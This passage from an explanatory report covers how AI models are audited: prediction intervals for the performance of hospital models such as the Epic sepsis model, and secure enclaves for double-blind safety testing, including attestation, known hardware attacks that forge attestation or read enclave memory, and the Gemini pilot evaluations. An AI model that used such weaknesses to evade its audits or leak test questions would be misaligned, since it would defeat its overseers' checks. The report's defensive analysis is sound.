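With $k = 5$ sites, the multiplier $t_{k-2}$ for a 95% interval is 3.182, and the standard error of the mean is 0.394. This gives

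$$1.865 \pm 3.182\sqrt{0.747 + 0.156} = 1.865 \pm 3.02,$$

or −1.16 to 4.89. Converted back to percentages, the interval runs from 24% to 99%.

A 95% *confidence interval* for the mean, calculated with the method Snell and colleagues recommend, runs only from 68% to 95%. It measures uncertainty about the average across hospitals, so a sixth hospital that used it to predict its own result would be far too confident.

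The prediction interval is wide partly because these hospitals differ so much. Even if the auditor knew that $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ exactly equalled their estimates, the range would be 54% to 97%. The rest of the width comes from having only five sites, which are too few to measure the spread between hospitals reliably. The formula allows for this by using a multiplier of 3.182 instead of the usual 1.96. In this example, a 95% confidence interval for $\tau^2$ runs from about 0.26 to 6.4. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* gives a real example from five trials of a treatment for bone pain, with an estimate of 1.06 and an interval from 0.11 to 20.6. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends publishing an interval for $\tau$ as well, since a prediction interval does not convey this uncertainty.

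Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow the prediction interval, because the sampling variance is already tiny. Testing at 30 hospitals would narrow it to about 52% to 98%, assuming the same underlying spread.

The result also depends on the formula. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced this interval in 2009 in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, which presents $k-2$ as a compromise rather than a consequence of theory. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* uses $k-1$, which would raise the lower limit from 24% to 32%. Keeping $k-2$ but estimating $\tau^2$ by the popular DerSimonian–Laird method would lower it from 24% to 16%. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the scores.

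Even for a correct 95% prediction interval, 95% coverage is at best an average over many repeated analyses, so a single interval may cover more or less than that. In simulations with few studies, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that many intervals covered almost all the true values, while others covered far fewer than 95%. The forecast also assumes that the new hospital resembles the tested ones, so a children's hospital, for example, could learn little from five that treat adults.

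### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, released a model to alert staff to patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the ranking measure used in the COVID-19 contest, and guessing gives a score of 0.5.

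The model scored much lower at outside hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results covering more than 900,000 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In a 2021 study of 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

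Applying the formula above to the 11 published values gives a prediction interval of about 0.49 to 0.78. At another hospital, the model could have been useless or could have worked about as well as Epic reported. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the 11 results come from only two health systems, with nine from hospitals in one network and two from Michigan.

Within the network, the model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. About 12% of their patients had sepsis. At the two hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, the AUROC was 0.72. Disease frequency alone does not change an AUROC, so the patients probably differed in other ways. Hospitals with more sepsis may also have more patients who are very ill for other reasons, which would make it harder to pick out those with sepsis.

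Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Each system analysed its own records, and the researchers combined the results without sharing patient data. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version scored higher than the original at every site, but its scores still differed considerably between sites.

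Wong and colleagues could say more than the FeTS organisers about why scores differed, because they had summary statistics on the patients. The model did better where more of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites that were only specialist referral centres, whose patients stayed longer and had more sepsis. With only four sites, these explanations are plausible but unproven.

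The statistics also showed how many sepsis cases the headline scores left out. The model cannot give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. They made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 therefore doesn't measure how well the model works for the excluded patients. That score also covers each patient's whole stay. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when the researchers tested whether individual predictions correctly signalled sepsis within the next four hours. An auditor comparing hospitals has to make sure they all calculate their scores in the same way.

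As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Adjusting the model and testing it locally

A hospital with a poor score can try to adjust the model. What this can achieve depends on whether the problem lies in *discrimination*, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk, or in *calibration*, which is how well its predicted risks match what happens. *Recalibration* leaves the model alone and corrects its output:

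$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Here logit means log-odds. The hospital estimates $a$ and $b$ from its own patients. Changing $a$ corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall, and setting $b$ below 1 makes them less extreme. For example, if a model predicts an average risk of 10% where the true rate is 5%, the hospital needs an $a$ of roughly −0.75, and a patient's predicted risk of 20% would drop to about 11%.

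If $b$ is positive, the correction keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC. It would not have improved the ranking at the hospital where the first Epic model scored 0.54.

Calibration can also look better on average than it is at individual hospitals. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, it predicted 1.02 times as many cases as there were, which is nearly perfect. But the 95% confidence interval was wide for so many patients, from 0.79 to 1.32.

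The simplest adjustment is to change the alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, and Emory at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Tumour outlines are harder to correct, because there is no single predicted risk to shift up or down. Zenk and colleagues think that current models may need adapting to each institution before widespread use. Only one of the five FeTS entries was designed to handle differences between hospitals. It adjusted some of its internal settings to the scans it was processing, and came ninth out of 41.

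Adjusting a model changes it, so an auditor has to test it again on patients whose records weren't used in the adjustment. In Wong and colleagues' study, the four health systems each tuned the second Epic model on past patients before installing it, and the researchers tested it on later patients. Because every site tuned the model, the study cannot show how well it works without tuning.

Patel et al. and Wong et al. both recommend that hospitals test the models on their own patients (*local validation*). This measures how well a model performs at a particular hospital, which the prediction interval cannot do, but it needs enough cases. If a model gets 84% right, a test on 200 patients has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and a test on 50 has one of about 10. Testing a model for a rare condition takes more patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 2.2% of encounters involved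 sepsis, a test would need about 4,500 encounters to include 100 sepsis cases. A small hospital might wait a long time for that many, and would have to rely more on results from similar hospitals.

A model's score can also depend on whether it is tested before or after staff can see its alerts. Staff who see the alerts may order more cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. A hospital can avoid this problem by first recording the model's predictions without showing them to staff. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals were already relying on the alerts to treat patients.

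## How does a secure enclave keep both the test and the model secret?

Federated evaluation leaves a copy of the model at every hospital, which the owners of the leading commercial models will not accept. A secure enclave avoids this problem by running the test in a protected part of a computer. The auditor and the model owner each send encrypted files to the enclave, which releases only the result they agreed to share.

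Cloud companies already rent out such machines. On an ordinary cloud server, each customer's programs run in a *virtual machine*, which behaves like a separate computer but shares its hardware with others. A program called the *hypervisor* manages the virtual machines, and whoever controls it can read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features meant to block the hypervisor's access to the memory of a chosen virtual machine, which then serves as the enclave. Large AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protection.

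### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

In their account of the Gemini test, Trask and colleagues explain that the protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, an attacker could sign false statements that would pass the same check.

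Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a separate key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The processor uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, so a cloud operator who copies the memory should get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

Encryption keeps outsiders from looking in, but the auditor also needs to know what is running inside. A perfectly sealed enclave could still contain a program that sends the test questions to the model owner. To rule this out, the enclave *measures* its software as it starts. Each layer computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A common way to combine the hashes is

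$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, L_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the next layer of software, $m_{i-1}$ is the result so far, $\|$ means joining the two together, and $H$ is the hash function. A change of one character in any layer changes the final measurement.

The chip then signs an *attestation* report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, define this as a signature on the hash of the code and a *nonce*, a random number that the person asking for the report has just chosen. Trask and colleagues' version also includes a public key from the enclave:

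$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(m, n, pk_E)$$

Here $sk$ is the chip's private signing key, $m$ is the measurement and $n$ is the nonce. The nonce shows that the report is fresh. Without it, an attacker could save a valid report from an enclave and present it again months later.

The last item, $pk_E$, is the public half of a key pair that the enclave generates when it starts. The private half never leaves the enclave, so only the software described in the report can read a message encrypted with $pk_E$. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use such a key to get the test questions and model weights into the enclave secretly. The auditor generates a new key $k$, encrypts the questions with it, and sends them to the enclave along with a copy of $k$ encrypted with the enclave's public key. The model owner does the same with the weights, using a different key. The cloud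 operator passes the files to the enclave but cannot read them.

Before sending any files, each party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it chose, and that every measurement has the expected value. If any check fails, the party doesn't send its files. Each party can run these checks itself, so neither has to accept the other's verdict.

### Why the fingerprint needs a reproducible build

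The last of those checks works only if the auditor knows what the measurement should be. Suppose the report gives a measurement starting with 8f2c. The auditor would notice if the enclave ran different software tomorrow, but can't tell from the number what the software does. The software's publisher might say that 8f2c is the fingerprint of the source code on its website, but the auditor would have to take the publisher's word for it.

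A *reproducible build* solves this by turning the same source code into exactly the same program file every time, whoever does it. Ordinary builds often don't, for example because they insert the date into the file. With a reproducible build, the auditor can read the source code, build the program, compute its hash and compare. An auditor without the staff to do this can ask a specialist. Every honest specialist will get the same hash, so a single one who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swapped program.

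Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the processor's microcode and security firmware, because these layers are closed-source. Trask and colleagues accept this because the auditor already has to trust the manufacturer's signature. They also point out that these layers are identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot give one auditor a doctored version. The chip's signing key depends on the layers' version numbers, and an auditor can reject any version that is too old.

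The gaps in what outsiders can verify are harder to justify higher up the software stack. Google's Confidential Space, which hosted the Gemini test, runs an operating system with public source code and published measurements, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because each one takes a private signing key as an input.

### Protecting two customers from each other

Chip makers designed enclaves for a single customer who does not trust the cloud provider. That customer chooses the software and knows what it does. An audit has two customers who don't fully trust each other, and both bring files and programs into the same enclave. Memory encryption cannot stop the model owner's program from copying the auditor's questions, because the program and the questions are both inside the enclave.

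The enclave's software therefore has to enforce the separation. If it allowed remote login, an administrator could wait until the auditor had checked the attestation report, then log in and change the code. Trask and colleagues describe an operating system that disables remote login, keyboard, mouse and screen. Its applications have little or no ability to send messages out.

An old puzzle shows how two parties can then use the enclave safely. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither wants to disclose a bank balance. They agree on a short open-source program that accepts two balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program. Both check the attestation report to confirm that the enclave is running the program they read, then send in their balances. If one has \$12 million and the other \$9 million,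 the poorer one learns only that the other has more than \$9 million, which they can infer from the announcement and their own balance.

This works because both millionaires can read all the code and only the balances are secret. An audit can work the same way if the scoring program and the software that runs the model are public, so that only the questions and the weights need to stay hidden. Schnabl and colleagues suggest putting any public model code into the open-source image that the enclave measures. Their design also runs the model and the test in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that keeps malicious code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.

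### When the code is secret too

A company may not want to show an auditor the code that runs its best model, since the code could reveal how the model is built. The auditor may also want to hide its scoring method. If both keep their code secret, each side must approve a program that it cannot fully read.

Trask and colleagues address this by examining the code's components. The inference code, which turns a question into an answer, may be a trade secret as a whole, but much of it consists of steps such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, which can come from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. Anyone can inspect the function that adds two arrays and confirm that it never opens a network connection.

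The model owner can therefore show the auditor most of the code and redact the rest. A software library, syft-restrict, checks that the redacted parts use only functions on an agreed *allow-list*. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave or write it to a place from which something else would send it out. For example, redacted code that multiplies two arrays and adds a third passes the check, but if it also tries to contact another computer, it fails and the auditor can refuse to go ahead. The auditor learns that the redacted steps cannot transmit the questions, but not how the company combines those steps. The auditor can redact its scoring code under the same rule.

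The guarantee is incomplete if the allow-list does not cover all the code. In the Gemini test, Google's code relied on some proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the auditors could not inspect or allow-list everything.

Even with full coverage, the result has to leave the enclave. Hidden scoring code might return a number whose digits encode some of the model's weights. As in the hospital example, a single score can leak very little, but thousands of written answers could leak far more. Schnabl and colleagues limit the leakage by letting the test code output only one aggregated result. That suits a multiple-choice exam better than a safety test in which people have to read the answers to grade them.

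If the answers leave the enclave, they should go only to the auditor, because an answer often repeats part of its question. Duddu and He point out that a language model inside an enclave can still leak confidential inputs through its outputs. Their remedy is to train the model to resist repeating secrets and to add a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. In an audit, the monitor could change the answers that the auditor is trying to grade.

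### The protocol step by step

Trask and colleagues combine these ideas in a seven-step procedure that uses PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with data one cannot see:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and inference code, the auditor gathers the questions and scoring code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts and pays for an enclave with a GPU, usually from a cloud provider. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
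3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test. The other party downloads the mock and uses it to develop and try out its own code. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real files and its code, with redactions if it needs them.
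6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with evidence that the redacted parts call only functions on the allow-list. It reviews the code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

The mock versions in step 4 serve the same purpose as the fake data that Dailymotion gave its researchers. An auditor might get a dummy chatbot that accepts questions in the right format and returns nonsense, which is enough to find most programming errors before the real run.

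The secret files enter the enclave in step 5, before either party has approved the other's code. Both parties rely on PySyft to leave the files alone until step 7, so the check in step 3 has to cover PySyft as well as the operating system.

After the test, the parties shut the enclave down, and the key to its memory is lost. In a design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. Anyone can later confirm which files produced the score without seeing them, but they cannot tell from the log whether the company sells the same model to its customers.

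### Whom the parties still have to trust

An enclave still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues say that breaking its guarantees would take collusion between the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer, and that an auditor who thinks this unlikely can be confident in the result.

The manufacturer is the hardest party to replace, because every other check relies on its certificates. The auditor may also depend on an attestation service, which checks the chip's report on the customer's behalf. In the Gemini test, Google's services signed and verified the report, and Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June that Confidential Space customers could have Intel's verification service check the environment instead. An auditor using an Intel processor already has to trust Intel, so this option removes Google from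 the verification step without adding another company to trust.

The developers of the enclave's software can also do harm through an honest mistake. Some of the best evidence on such mistakes comes from WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, built a system that uses enclaves to summarise users' messages with AI without letting Meta read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

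Several of the flaws were in the checks described above. The system loaded some settings after it had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed what the enclave did without invalidating the attestation report. The reports contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report indefinitely. The system also accepted the version the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so old, vulnerable firmware could have passed as up to date.

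Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws came from how Meta built the system rather than from the idea of an enclave, but expects other teams to make similar mistakes. Trask and colleagues' design includes a nonce and a version check that firmware cannot falsify, so on paper it avoids two of these problems. Only a detailed review of the finished system can establish whether any settings escape measurement.

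The connection to the enclave can fail too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the two together, and none prevented an attack in which a user checks a genuine enclave but sends data to a compromised machine. The weakness affects Meta's system, among others, and has a high severity rating. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's public key in the attestation report to tie the connection to the measured software. Given Sardar's results, an auditor would want specialists to test that link before sending any questions.

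### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have also found ways to break the hardware protection itself. The cloud operator, or someone with similar access, could have carried out the attacks below without the manufacturer's help.

| Attack | Made public | What it affected | Access the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD enclaves, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system |
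| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD enclaves on some recent processors | Administrative control of the server |
| TDXRay | April 2026 | Intel enclaves | Control of the server |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD enclaves | Brief physical access and control of the server's software |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD enclaves | Control of the hypervisor |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD enclaves | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware |

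Chip makers have generally fixed flaws that an attacker could exploit through software alone. For example, Fabricked could let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD had released fixes for its main server processors by the time it published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), which lists the firmware versions that customers should look for in an attestation report. AMD also fixed an earlier flaw, reported by Google, that could have removed an enclave's protection, and says customers can confirm from the attestation report that a server has the fix. An auditor who requires these versions does not have to take the cloud operator's word that it has installed the updates.

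However, updates take time to reach servers. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that both attacks let the host read data in an enclave, and that Mior can also change the enclave's memory and fake its attestation report. In laboratory tests on one processor, Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts. AMD had parts of the fixes ready in August and planned to give server makers the complete firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to get the update from their server maker.

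Intel has made similar repairs. In 2025 Google's engineers spent five months with Intel examining two advanced features of TDX. They found five vulnerabilities, all since patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. In August 2026 Intel (2026) released firmware updates for more TDX flaws, which it rated high severity.

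TDXRay lets a malicious host infer information by watching how an enclave uses shared parts of the processor. It drew a different response. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* describes such techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP is designed to stop, and also refers developers to existing good practice. Both companies leave prevention to the developers of the enclave's software. In an audit, that includes whoever writes the inference code, some of which the auditor may not be allowed to read.

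The sharpest disagreement is over physical access. Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, and says the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work extended earlier attacks to newer generations of its server processors. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

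AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access. The flaw falls outside AMD's stated scope, but the company still issued fixes for it as an extra layer of defence.

For audits, Schneier's objection seems right. An auditor uses an enclave to avoid having to trust the people who run the machine, and those people have physical access to it. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but that claim is too strong after TEE.fail. The later DDRop attack needs only one short visit to the server, and the parts cost \$159. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists people who might have that access, including data-centre technicians, anyone who handles the equipment before delivery, and officials with legal powers. On Intel's TDX, which the Gemini test used,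 the attack can also forge the evidence that an enclave is running trusted software. The researchers told Intel and AMD about the attack before publication.

A forged report could do more damage to an audit than a leak. If the test questions leak, the auditor can write new ones, though this takes work. But if the model owner can produce a valid-looking report while running different software, the auditor may publish a score from a test that was not run as agreed.

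Despite these attacks, an enclave still protects the test questions better than the owner's ordinary interface does. Seeing the questions in an enclave requires a deliberate attack, and several of these attacks also require physical access to the server. The enclave therefore guards well against accidental contamination, but less well against a determined model owner that also runs the data centre.

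An auditor with that worry could ask for a cloud run by another company. The model owner would then have to put its weights on that company's hardware, possibly a competitor's, and would face the same physical attacks. The owner also has more to lose, because it cannot recall stolen weights, whereas the auditor can limit its losses by using only part of its question set and retiring those questions afterwards. An owner with its own cloud will probably insist on using it. Controls like Meta's may be a partial remedy. Meta restricted which processors its system would trust and published the identities of its authorised servers in external logs, which makes it harder to substitute a tampered machine.

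Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose later which attestation to trust. This makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three types of enclave has a 5% chance of being secretly broken, independently of the others. If the auditor accepts a score only when all three agree, a forger would need all three to be broken, which has a chance of $0.05^3$, or about 1 in 8,000. But the weights and the questions would be in three places, and the chance that at least one is broken is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. The real benefit would be smaller because the breaks are not independent. TEE.fail and DDRop each worked against both Intel and AMD.

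## What have trials of enclave-based audits shown?

Between 2024 and August 2026, four projects tested AI models inside secure enclaves. The 2024 and 2025 projects used public models and public questions, so an enclave failure would not have exposed anything confidential. In August 2026, Google let outsiders test a Gemini model with questions Google could not see, and MLCommons announced that MedPerf could test brain-scan models in an enclave on Google's cloud.

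| | GPT-2 trial (2024) | Attestable Audits (2025) | Gemini pilots (August 2026) | MedPerf in an enclave (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | OpenMined, Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute | One team at Cambridge University | Google, AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, OpenMined | Google Cloud, MLCommons, brain-tumour researchers |
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Brain-tumour models |
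| Test data | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's own prompts | Private MRI scans |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 GPU with an AMD processor | Four processor cores, no GPU | One H100 with an Intel processor | H100s with Intel processors |
| What stayed hidden | Nothing secret | Nothing secret | Weights from the auditors; prompts and answers from Google | Scans and model code, including from Google |
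| Running time | 28 minutes, mostly discussion | 1.84 tokens per second | Not published | Not published |
| Result | The procedure worked | 51.4% on a knowledge test | No score published | No score clearly from an enclave |
| Still unproved | Whether companies would risk real secrets | Whether it works for large models and rival parties | Whether it would stop a dishonest Google | Time, cost and acceptance by hospitals |

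### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, a rehearsal in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute replaced every secret with something public. They used GPT-2, an old language model that anyone can download, instead of an Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of the institute's confidential tests.

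Anthropic and the institute each set up a server holding its own file and a fake version of it. A researcher wrote the test code using the fake versions. Both organisations then read and signed the code. An enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud fetched the real files, ran GPT-2 on the five rows and returned the result to the researcher. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation.

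With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the result took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%, and the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. The 71 seconds are a poor guide to a full-sized audit, because the test used only five rows of data and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues attribute most of the delay to immature software.

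The 28 minutes do not include the time each organisation needed to approve the trial internally, which could be much longer. The team wanted to know how long approval would take, but published no figure. Approval times for GPT-2 and a public dataset would also be a poor guide to those for a company's best model.

The participants found the process too technical because it showed them low-level details of the enclave. They asked for something more like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, which did no harm because the model is public, but a company would want to hide its own model's architecture.

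### What Attestable Audits measured

Schnabl and colleagues published the most detailed measurements. They ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which tested its general knowledge, its summarising and whether its replies were toxic. Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU and had little memory, so the team compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

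To measure how much the enclave slowed the model, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processor cores and the uncompressed model on a GPU. Speeds are in *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | \$5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | \$2.61 | 52.6% |
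| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | \$3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | \$0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost about twice as much because the team had to rent a machine with eight cores to give the enclave four. The lack of a GPU slowed the enclave far more. At these speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

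Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices they give (\$5.80 and \$0.12) make it about 48 times as much. The lower figure matches the four CPU cores without an enclave, so it seems to reflect the cost of using CPUs instead of a GPU rather than the cost of the audit.

The enclave doesn't seem to have changed the scores. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, and the three compressed runs differed by much less than that. The uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher than the one in the enclave, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. An auditor who published the enclave score of 51.4% would therefore understate what the full model can do. The two models had similar rates of toxic replies, at 2.4% and 2.6%,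 but these represent only 12 and 13 replies, too few to show that compression doesn't affect the results of a safety test.

The design partly addresses this by letting the enclave itself compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. This proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, which the auditor would need to check some other way.

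The prototype also concentrated trust in one company, because Amazon was both the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer. One team supplied the model, the questions and the code, so the prototype could not show how a company and an auditor would settle a disagreement about any of them.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model that had been generally available for 13 months and was the fastest and cheapest in its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, carried out the first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out the second.

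AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons runs. MLCommons keeps a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model has processed, so that it can replace old ones. AVERI chose prompts meant to elicit help with cyberattacks, violent crime, self-harm, hate speech, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. AVERI's representatives had helped to define the hazards and what counts as a violation. Outside suppliers provided the prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with the people who wrote the definitions. Singapore's institute used its own private set, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

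Both evaluations used OpenMined's PySyft on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues describe a single rented machine with an Intel processor and one 80 GB H100 GPU. The enclave received the uncompressed weights as it started. Google's usual software for serving Gemini ran inside the enclave and took in questions through a channel between programs on the same machine, so serving the model did not require sending questions over a network.

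AVERI encrypted its prompts before the test, decrypted the answers afterwards, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers in either test. Trask and colleagues do not say who graded the answers in Singapore's test.

In the general design, scoring code runs next to the model inside the enclave, and only summary figures come out. In its test, AVERI graded the answers outside the enclave, so the attestation could support the claim that certain software had produced them, but not that AVERI had graded them correctly. Anyone relying on the score would have to trust AVERI's judgement, as they would a human examiner's. Human grading also limits the size of the test, because staff can only read so many replies.

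Neither evaluation led to a published safety score. *Double Blind Evals* also omits the number of prompts and the running time. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report of qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest that summarises AVERI's own account. The public therefore learned that the procedure works from start to finish, but nothing about how safe Gemini is.

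There is also no published evidence from the trial that hiding the questions changes the result. An auditor could test this by comparing Gemini's score on the reserved prompts with its score on prompts Google had already seen. If Gemini answered 95% of the old prompts safely and only 85% of the new ones, contamination would be one possible explanation, but the auditor would have to rule out that the new prompts were harder. Without such a comparison, the case for double-blind testing depends on evidence of contamination found elsewhere.

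If the enclave worked as intended in the pilots, Google still has not seen the evaluators' prompts, so AVERI and the Singapore institute can reuse them on a later Gemini model.

### What the Gemini pilots cost

Trask and colleagues state that the enclave adds less than 5% to computing time, or under three minutes to an hour-long test. But that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its own H100, and the pilots did not test it. OpenMined's account of the 2024 trial also borrowed a figure of under 5%, so the two reports don't corroborate each other. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues guessed at a much higher overhead, about five times, for a finished version of their system on GPUs.

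Google could easily narrow the gap between the 5% and fivefold slowdown estimates by timing Gemini on harmless prompts with the enclave's protection on and off. Even a fivefold slowdown might be tolerable for a small test on one GPU, but it would matter much more for an audit with millions of prompts or a model that occupies dozens of GPUs.

Trask and colleagues name the time people spent on legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of computing. They give no hours or costs from the 2026 pilots and refer instead to the 2024 trial, where the 28-minute call was consistent with this claim. The claim is plausible, but nobody has yet published the figures an auditor would need to plan a budget.

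OpenMined describes some of the work that takes time. Google's security, legal and engineering staff all had to examine an unfamiliar system. OpenMined also lists problems from earlier projects, such as connecting two organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls, continuing to work together when they update the software at different times, and writing code for files that its author may not open.

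A second audit should be quicker if lawyers can reuse a contract and reviewers have already approved most of the code. Singapore's evaluation came after AVERI's and used the same model, so it could have shown how much time this saves, but the published accounts do not compare the two. Trask and colleagues hope that standard software will eventually reduce the human work to almost nothing, and they make the same comparison with the browser padlock as the participants in 2024. Software could take over checking hashes, but it is harder to see how it could negotiate what the auditor may publish.

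### Where the pilots still relied on Google

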